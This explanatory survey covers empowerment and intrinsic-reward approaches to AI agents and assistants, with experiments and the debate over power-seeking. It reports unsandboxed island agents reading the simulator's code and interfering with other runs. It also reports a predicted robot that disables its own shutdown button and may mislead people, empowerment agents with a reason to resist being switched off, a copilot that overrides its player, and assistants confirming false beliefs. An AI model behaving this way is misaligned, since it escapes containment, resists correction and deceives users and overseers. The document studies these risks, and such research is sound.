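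Recordings of the players' speech suggest that some were pursuing goals of their own. Children talking to themselves said things like "I need meat!", and those who expressed goals in a larger share of their remarks also earned more achievements per life in the game (a correlation of 0.80). Only ten children spoke enough to include, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.95. The researchers note that stating goals may help children explore, or children keener to explore may state more goals.

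### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to a body in a simulated world. They ran 13 separate copies for 30 hours each, all named Eko and using the Claude Opus 4.7 model. They did not calculate an intrinsic reward or train the agents on one.

The world is an island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point is called the Spire. An agent receives a text description of every object and its position, and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The designers also included a hidden rule that the rock creates new cubes when it hits with enough force.

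Each session began with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, a program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the program cleared the conversation and restored the island to its starting state, but the agent kept its folder of files. One file was a log of past events, and another held knowledge and techniques. Five minutes before each reset, the program prompted the agent to update its memory.

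No message mentioned a task, but a file called SOUL.md described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning new things. The template for the knowledge file included instructions to separate tested facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows such instructions is more likely to run experiments than to do nothing. The researchers also ran five agents without SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt, but their later tests of learning used only the agents that had the file.

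The 13 agents started in identical conditions but spent their time very differently. Most climbed, stacked cubes and tested the physics of the island. Eight reached the top of the Spire. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Agent 12 never went onto a raised platform. It drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

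Agents sometimes rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop. In earlier trials with longer sessions, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced hourly resets. The agents therefore stayed active for 30 hours partly because a program kept restarting them and asking them to go on.

### Judging whether it was play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, drawn from philosophers, historians and biologists who have studied it in people and animals:

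- **Self-made rules.** One agent built a monument surrounded by eight cubes, then tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** Agent 12 checked a list of its earlier drawings so that it could choose a new shape.
- **Make-believe.** Another agent arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and stood at four o'clock as the hour hand.
- **Activity for its own sake.** An agent that had recorded 50 cycles of juggling later worked out that the catches had happened too quickly to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

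To compare models, the researchers had a language model read transcripts with model names removed. It picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on the four signs, using examples of ordinary human play as reference points. Over ten hours, agents running Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the total score of agents running Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. The totals add up all episode scores, so an agent that did more would score higher even if each episode were no more playful.

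The evidence also relies heavily on what the agents wrote. Twelve blocks in a circle are a clock only because the agent called them one, and language models are trained on much human writing in which people say such things. Cloos and colleagues say they are describing behaviour, and they leave open whether the agents experienced anything like enjoyment. Judged as behaviour, the examples fit the criteria well. The juggling episode is particularly hard to explain as mere narration, because the agent checked its record against the timing of events in the simulator.

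### Using the experience later

The researchers then gave each of the 13 agents a goal and one hour in a fresh copy of the island. Another 13 agents with empty memory files received the same goals:

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
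| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores overall, but two towers had only 4 blocks | Similar scores overall, all above 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building more towers requires using the rock to create new cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this during their 30 hours. The underlying model did not change, so the agents could have learned only through the files.

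The researchers could test this explanation by intervention, unlike the correlations in the game studies. When they deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed the same. They also deleted another agent's notes about throwing a block in mid-jump, which makes the block fly much higher. That agent's time to get a block onto the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this technique. A coding model had added the rule behind it when writing the program for the world.

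The agents also learned things that were wrong. One wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built significantly taller towers after the researchers removed this belief. Another concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no aerodynamics. An agent with no assigned task may have little reason to revisit a mistaken note, and nobody else was checking the files.

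The experiment gives good evidence that the agents learned something useful without a task. It doesn't show that having no task helped, because the comparison agents had no experience of any kind. Agents that spent 30 hours on assigned building projects, or that were told to learn as much as possible about the island, might have done even better. Three edited agents are also a small sample, and the researchers selected them.

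As in the experiments with reward-free pretraining, people supplied the goals before they measured success. They could do so in one sentence of plain English, whereas a behavioural foundation model would have needed rewards for a set of recorded states. This is much less work for the supervisor, but the benefit comes from the language model's earlier training, not from the 30 hours of practice.

### What the island agents already knew

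Opus 4.7 had trained on human text and with rewards before it reached the island. Agent 9 laid out Orion and several other constellations in cubes, but nothing on the island could have taught an agent the shape of Orion or the rules of bowling. The model's sense of what is worth doing with twelve blocks came largely from people, and the file describing Eko as curious reinforced part of it.

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents were not just replaying memorised examples, because the world was new and what they learned there improved their later results. This argument is convincing for techniques such as the mid-jump throw, but less so for the choice of activities, since a model can apply a familiar idea, such as a sundial or a Christmas tree, to unfamiliar objects. The study is therefore evidence about practice without a task. Agents that train from scratch on intrinsic rewards, like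 those in the earlier simulated worlds, are a better test of what can develop without human goals, and they developed much less varied behaviour.

The agents also explored beyond the area the researchers intended, so a supervisor who assigns no task still has to specify what an agent must leave alone. In early runs without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach), some agents read the island simulator's source code. Some found other runs and began interacting with them. Others inferred from folder names and arrangement that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it was testing. The researchers then isolated each agent from the simulator's code, the other runs and the internet. They recommend extra monitoring and containment for agents that choose their own activities, because self-direction can conflict with following instructions.

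## Experiments in helping people without knowing their goals

The island agents received their goals in plain English before anyone scored them. An assistant often has to act before the person it is helping has said what they want. Many assistants infer the goal from the person's movements, which works badly when there are many possible goals or when the true one is missing from the assistant's list of candidates. Another approach is to train the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, so that they can reach more of the outcomes they might want. The intrinsic reward then measures the person's options instead of the assistant's own.

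### A blocked doorway

Suppose a person stands in a hallway and a heavy box blocks the only way out. Beyond the box are a kitchen, an office and a bedroom. If the hallway and the three rooms each count as one place, the person can reach only the hallway, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A robot could push the box into an alcove, which would let the person reach all four places and raise their empowerment to 2 bits. It could also push the box against the office door, which would leave three places within reach, or 1.58 bits.

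A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the alcove, which helps the person whichever room they are heading for. A robot that has guessed the person is going to the kitchen has no reason to prefer the alcove to the office door. If the guess is wrong, the robot may shut the person out of the room they wanted.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", express the idea as a reward function:

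R(s_a, s_h) = R₀(s_a, s_h) + c × Emp(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, Emp(s_h) is the human's empowerment, and c is the weight on empowerment. Designers still write part of the reward, R₀, which covers requirements that don't depend on the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

The assistant also needs to know what the person can do. In an illustration with four doors, opening one that is too small for the person doesn't increase their empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to a place they can already reach. Carrying the person into a room doesn't increase it either, unless they have more options there.

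### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person, who always moved straight towards a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The researchers compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from a list of candidates. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

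| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

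Empowerment was slower but never failed. The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on the goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. A real person would probably point or complain, so the experiment may exaggerate the disadvantage of inferring goals.

Next, 20 people played the spacecraft game Lunar Lander with a copilot that could override their controls. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers used a rough substitute, the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included this variance as a bonus and 17% when it didn't. With the bonus, they agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control over the lander, but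 the difference in reported control was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the target, although they couldn't see where it was, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to a task reward. Du and colleagues tried values of c, the weight on empowerment, from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which produced the best results. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can still go almost anywhere, unlike one that has landed, so an assistant rewarded only for preserving options can get more reward by stopping the player from finishing. The researchers could choose a suitable weight because they knew that the players wanted to land.

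### Estimating empowerment in a kitchen

Random simulations become less useful as the number of possible outcomes grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore train the assistant on what they call effective empowerment:

E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely. Like Hafner and colleagues' version of empowerment, this measure includes only the options a person uses, so an open door that the person never tries adds nothing to it.

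The assistant estimates this quantity by learning two scores:

1. One score measures how well a later state fits the current state and both parties' actions. Training teaches a network to pick the state that really followed from a set of decoys.
2. The other score is similar but leaves out the person's action.
3. The assistant's reward is the difference between the scores, which approximates log P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) − log P(s⁺ | s, a_R), where a_R is the robot's action and a_H the human's.

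Suppose a person who steps towards the kitchen has a 40% chance of being there later, compared with 10% averaged over all the steps they might take. If they end up in the kitchen, the assistant's reward is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If a box blocks every route, the step makes no difference to where they go, and the reward is zero.

On the grid with two blocks, this method matched that of Du and colleagues, though it took longer to learn. With more blocks, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then tried Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The human cook was a program trained to imitate people's play. The table shows the average game reward in three kitchens:

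| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every kitchen, 21% to 40% above a random assistant, but the baselines were weak. The assistant that inferred rewards did no better than the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third. In one game, the effective empowerment assistant waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the human's lead in this way isn't always the quickest way to finish a dish.

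Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. They assume that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the person tends to choose better actions with a consistency β, and that the horizon is long enough. Then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where the average reward lies between 0 and 1. With β = e, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. This is only a minimum. If the person already averages 0.8, raising their empowerment to 0.36 lifts the guarantee to 0.6 and may not help them at all. The assumption about rewards is also a prior over tasks, much like those Ollivier studied, and few people have goals spread evenly over every possible state of a kitchen.

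The researchers mention a more personal limitation. Having a child leaves a couple with fewer options for holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having one for that reason. How much this matters depends partly on whether people want empowerment for its own sake, a dispute covered in the next section.

### Finishing predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which often suggest too much code at once. A programmer may accept a long suggestion and then have to spend time fixing one wrong assumption in it. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

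The training program takes a finished piece of code, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how probable each following token is. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ p(continuation | code so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, and all four have 0.46. With η = 0.32, the minimum is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

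The link to empowerment is that the information a programmer's next token carries about the finished program can't exceed that token's entropy. Predictable tokens therefore give the programmer little influence, and the assistant can write them without taking much away. Unpredictability is an imperfect sign of an important choice, though, because the name of a variable may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

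Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems. The solutions were written by Gemma-3-27B, a language model that also played the programmer in the main simulated tests. The simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with an Empower assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B as with the best alternative. Empower also led to more solved problems when a different model played the programmer, so the result doesn't depend entirely on matching the training data to the simulated user.

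Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. After 25 minutes alone with a Python problem, they spent 15 minutes with each. The alternative to Empower was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no real preference, a majority at least that large would occur about 1.5% of the time. Eleven (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The program also recorded what people did:

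| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

These figures fit the idea of a less intrusive assistant, but shorter suggestions could explain some of them. Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter on average, while deletions fell by only 26%. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of choosing where to stop from the benefit of any training on similar code. The reported results cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, not whether they solved more problems.

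The threshold also required human judgement, because someone had to decide how much of the program to leave to the programmer. In a pilot study, participants tended to prefer η = 4, so the researchers used that value with people instead of the 0.32 from the simulated tests. Setting η to 4 allows continuations with a probability as low as 1/16, or about 6%.

### Scrambled controls

Information measures can also fail to reflect whether a person's actions have the effects they intend. Suppose three buttons, labeled "kitchen", "office" and "bedroom", each open the room they name. The buttons give the person log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. If someone secretly rewires them so that "kitchen" opens the office, "office" opens the bedroom and "bedroom" opens the kitchen, the person still has 1.58 bits of empowerment.

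Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out that randomly rearranging the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites this weakness when discussing empowerment as assistance. Reddy, Levine and Dragan proposed also rewarding the interface when the user's commands depend closely on the current situation, assuming that people give noisier commands when controls are confusing. This remedy uses the person's behaviour as evidence about what they want, which brings back some of the inference that the empowerment objective was meant to avoid.

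### Harm to bystanders

Helping one person can also take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using Disempower-Grid, a set of five-by-five grid worlds with walls and boxes. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards separate goals, and when either arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns to help only the user.

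The researchers estimated empowerment by how much a person's next action affected their position three steps later. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities:

| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when it maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when it infers the user's goal |
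|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows, where empowerment did less harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant estimates the user's options by assuming the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them.

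The paper counts any reduction as harm, however small, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were random would count as harmful in about half of the layouts. Rates near 50% are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The individual cases are more convincing. One empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third case, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

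One way to protect the bystander is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where people had to collect a key before they could score. Maximising only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than in the main experiment. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward. The researchers gave both people equal weight, but note that facts alone can't determine whose interests should come first.

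### A fair objective for many people

A sum treats a large gain for one person as compensation for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different total, published in August 2026. They build it in four steps:

- **Capability:** C(g) is the discounted probability that a person would reach goal g if they tried. It equals 1 once they have reached it.
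- **Individual power:** I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals the person might have.
- **Power across people:** P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over everyone.
- **Long-term power:** L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ], where the inner sum runs over future time steps and E averages over possible futures.

They derive most of this from conditions that a good measure should meet. The measure of individual power should favour goals that a person can attain reliably, which requires ζ > 1. With ζ = 2, two goals certain to succeed give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give 0 bits. Across people, the measure should not depend on who is who, should rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, and should give no weight to someone whose power is unlimited. Some losses to one person should be impossible to offset with gains for another. The parameters η and ρ make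 the robot avoid periods of low power and uncertain futures.

Suppose the user and the bystander can each reliably attain four goals, so they have 2 bits each. With ξ = 1, the total P compares with a simple sum as follows:

| Outcome | User's power | Bystander's power | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| User gains what the bystander loses | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| User gains a great deal, bystander loses a little | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.997 |
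| Both gain a little | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.20 |

A robot that maximised the sum would choose the third outcome. Under P, no gain for the user can make up for the bystander's lost bit. A larger ξ protects people more strongly. With ξ = 2, taking someone's last bit is unacceptable even if three others who have 1 bit each gain unlimited power. Someone still has to choose ξ, which is a moral decision.

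The measure also needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal. The robot never estimates which goal a person has, but it must predict what they would do if, for example, they wanted to reach the kitchen, and how often they would make a mistake. This solves the problem of the scrambled buttons, provided the model accounts for what the person believes about the labels. Someone who wants the kitchen presses "kitchen" and ends up in the office, so their capability to reach the kitchen falls. The measure is only as accurate as the model of behaviour, and the designers must also supply a set of possible goals that covers every state.

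Heitzig and Potham derive their robot's likely behaviour in very small models but report no experiments. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer the person as many options as possible, while their robot would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. If the person gives a wrong command 10% of the time, their robot would ask for one confirmation before acting.

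Other predictions are less reassuring. In most versions of one model, the robot lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another if the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, including the training of its world model and the choice of possible goals.

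### Approval from real users

Companies often rely on user approval to train assistants. This avoids defining empowerment, but users may approve of conversations that they would later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such conversations among 1.5 million from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai.

Their definition of disempowerment differs from a loss of options. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to cause any of these. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that their family is spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

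Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had above-average approval. Approval was below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, because these signs often included expressions of regret. But it remained above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

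The ratings are limited evidence because each covers a whole conversation, only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Users may also have liked these conversations for other reasons, such as warmth or practical help.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people and other raters would favour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. On these prompts, training on the preference model would probably neither fix the problem nor make it much worse.

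These findings give a reason to look for a training signal other than immediate approval, but they don't show that an empowerment objective would work better, because the study didn't test an assistant trained on one. The definitions also differ. Someone whose assistant wrongly calls their partner abusive can still stay or leave, so a count of their options would show no loss. Leaving may reduce their options, even if it was what they truly wanted. Heitzig and Potham's measure would count a false belief as a loss if it stopped a person from reaching their goals, but it could reward a false belief that helped.

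The programming study has a related weakness, because its clearest result was people's preference between assistants after 15 minutes with each. A more direct test would train one assistant on approval and another on an empowerment objective, then ask their users weeks later which decisions they regretted.

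## Arguments over whether removing the reward removes the specification problem

The empowering assistants didn't need to know a person's goal, but their designers still had to choose weights, thresholds and models of human behaviour. Whether this is progress depends on what the specification problem is. Leaving out the reward formula would help a great deal if the problem is that people write bad formulas. But if someone also has to tell a machine what matters, in a form that training can use, people may end up doing the same work when they make those design choices.

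### The case for leaving the reward out

Leaving out the task reward would remove the usual target of specification gaming. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for high readings on a brain scanner that detects happiness. The agent could get more reward by tampering with the scanner than by making people happy. It would also have a reason to prevent repairs, because a repaired scanner would give lower readings. Training without such a reward doesn't create these incentives.

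However, intrinsic rewards are measurements too. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, points out that if empowerment depends on what an agent senses, an agent in a text-based world could nearly maximise it with a command that echoes whatever it types. A mirror would have a similar effect in a three-dimensional world. He suggests measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead. An agent that plays with echoes is gaming its objective, although this usually wastes training rather than making an unfinished task look done.

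Another argument concerns when people specify the goal. An untrained agent has no concept of kindness or cleanliness, so a reward has to build up the goal from examples. Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, proposes letting the agent learn about the world first, then having people choose its goal from the concepts it has formed. He compares the usual method to teaching an alien the word "kindness" by showing it people helping each other. The alien might settle on a related but wrong idea, such as charity with a negative connotation. Teaching would be easier if the teacher could read the alien's mind and point when it thought of kindness, or if they shared some language.

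Herd describes three ways to do this with a trained system:

- Prompt the agent to think about human flourishing, record its internal activity, and adjust the network so that it values that concept highly. This idea comes from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher.
- Give a language-model agent its goal in ordinary words.
- Use interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a network, to find both the desired concept and the process that searches for plans, then aim the search at the concept.

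Herd expects the concepts to be richer than those an agent could learn from a reward, because an agent that learns by prediction learns in detail what happened, while a reward is a single number. But people could still choose the wrong concept, or one that fails in unfamiliar situations, and further training could change what the concept means inside the network. He therefore favours a modest goal, roughly "do what I mean and check with me", so that people can still correct the system.

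Waiting also spares the supervisor the need to predict loopholes in behaviour that doesn't exist yet. As with the zero-shot agents, the supervisor can try another goal if the first one fails, as long as the agent lets people replace its goal.

### Predicting what people will judge best

Some proposals for reward-free agents replace reward maximisation with prediction. One such design works as follows:

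1. Train a model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge.
2. Train it further on questions and answers.
3. At each decision, describe the situation and the user's values in words, and ask which action is best.
4. Carry out the answer.

The model should then predict which action people will consider best in hindsight. The safety argument is that training a model to match recorded answers gives it no incentive to change the world so that its answers come true.

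A question about playing cards is supposed to test this. The questioner tells the model that they will put down the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no", then asks whether the card will be a heart. A model that chooses its answer to be right will answer "yes", which guarantees success. According to the argument, a model that merely predicts will answer "no", because only a quarter of cards are hearts.

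That reasoning holds only if the model predicts that it will say "no". If it assigns probability q to saying "yes", the probability of a heart is q + (1 − q)/4, which is above one half whenever q is above one third. A pure predictor that gives both answers equal probability should therefore also say "yes". A "no" is some evidence that a model isn't steering events, but a "yes" gives the tester very little information.

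The same circularity matters more in real decisions, where one action may be good for the user and another bad but likely to persuade the user that it was right. Whichever action the model names, its prediction will come true, so accuracy alone doesn't favour the honest one. The proposed remedy is to add training examples that favour honesty, such as text games in which the model could win by exploiting a bug but the recorded answer is a legitimate move. Several earlier versions of the model, and perhaps a person, would review later examples and keep only those on which nearly all of them agreed. People would still have to write the first examples, which amounts to specifying the goal by demonstration.

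Designers can also include questions whose answers can be checked later, such as what the temperature will be in four months. These would improve the model's knowledge of what its actions will cause. But measurements can't establish which action was best, because that depends on who is judging, when, and by what values. People may also learn too late, or never, how good an action was, as the ratings from misled Claude.ai users suggested.

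### Control as a means or an end

Critics of removing the reward worry about what replaces it. Agents with many different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping their options open, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, distinguishes between wanting such things as a means and wanting them as an end. For example, a sick novelist may want to stay alive to finish a book, while someone else wants to live as long as possible because life is wonderful. Byrnes thinks building an AI system that values its own survival as an end would be a terrible idea.

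An agent rewarded for its own empowerment values control in this second way. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for a clean floor and dust lies two moves away, switching it off would lower its return from −1.90 to −10. Once the dust is in the bag, its return is 0 whether it is on or off, provided no new dust arrives. If the robot is instead rewarded for one-step empowerment, its empowerment is at least 1.58 bits in every cell of the room and 0 bits when it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off however clean the floor is.

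The danger depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Byrnes traces instrumental convergence to preferences about the future, especially weeks or months ahead, because efforts to gain power take time to produce benefits. An agent that cares only about its options over the next few seconds would have little use for an elaborate plan. It would also be less useful, so designers have a reason to make it plan further ahead.

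### POWER and its critics

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a formal account of why many goals favour control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their definition and disputes what follows from it. The definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the return from state s under the best policy for a reward function R, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, because power should concern only the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

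Suppose an agent can enter either a switched-off state, which it can never leave, or one of three rooms, which it can then move between freely. A separate coin toss sets the reward in each of these four places to 1 or 0. The switched-off state has a POWER of 0.5, because the agent is stuck with whatever reward it finds there. Each room has a POWER of 0.875, because the agent can settle in a room with a reward of 1 unless all three rooms have a reward of 0.

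Empowerment is also higher for the rooms, at 1.58 bits against 0, but it differs from POWER because it counts distinguishable outcomes, whether or not the difference matters to anyone. If the three rooms always had the same reward as each other, their POWER would fall to 0.5, while their empowerment would stay at 1.58 bits.

Turner and colleagues also proved that keeping options open is optimal for most rewards, in a particular sense. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four places in 24 different orders. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the best policy avoids being switched off. Their theorem generalises this to cases where the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, and the agent can't reach those futures by any other route. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at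 the expense of others.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics. He first objects that POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent might seek it to help humanity or save whales. He also argues that avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

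He next imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine such states and the three rooms, Dreamland would contain the highest reward in three quarters of the orders, so most rewards would favour going there. If the theorem describes real agents, designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if real agents would treat all the dream states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

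Finally, we may learn little about the agents people actually build by shuffling rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He expects reasonably well-chosen training to teach a superintelligent agent enough about morality to avoid most of the shuffled alternatives.

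These objections weaken the claim that almost any goal leads to a catastrophic pursuit of power. They are less reassuring about an agent trained only on empowerment. Its designer chose control as its objective, so predicting that it will seek control does not require averaging over possible rewards. Its training may also include nothing about helping or robbing people, in which case it would lack the moral learning on which Thorstad relies. His point about degree still applies, since the empowerment agents in the grids only stood in the middle of a room. Such an agent would also choose Dreamland if its designer had counted every dream state as a different outcome, because its empowerment would be 3.17 bits there and 1.58 bits in the rooms.

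Thorstad's optimism about moral learning rests partly on language models. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that the aim was to reduce suffering. Byrnes argues that understanding an intended goal isn't the same as adopting it. If aliens proved they had created humans to eat their children, people would understand the intention and still refuse. A model's answer in a conversation is good evidence that it understands the moral point, but weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with a goal and the means to pursue it.

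### Cannell's case for empowering humans

If nearly every long-term goal benefits from control, an AI system might serve people well by giving them more of it. Cannell argues that a safe system therefore doesn't need a detailed model of human values. In his account, a selfish and an altruistic agent could be almost identical. Both would predict possible futures and estimate how much control someone would have in each, but the selfish agent would choose the future that gave it the most control, while the altruistic agent would choose the one that gave people the most.

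Cannell acknowledges that this similarity also creates a problem. An altruistic agent would first seek power for itself to help people later, so for some time it might speak and act like a selfish agent. He suggests testing agents in isolated simulations and inspecting their internal workings.

One reply to Jacob Cannell's post, which Byrnes (2022) echoes in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, is that people don't want only the means to their ends. They also value fun, friendship and beauty for their own sake, and enjoying these often uses up options. Suppose someone has saved enough for any one of ten holidays. Before booking, they have log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of choice, and after paying for one they have none. An assistant that always maximised their remaining options would discourage them from ever going, and a more capable one might try to make them lose interest in holidays.

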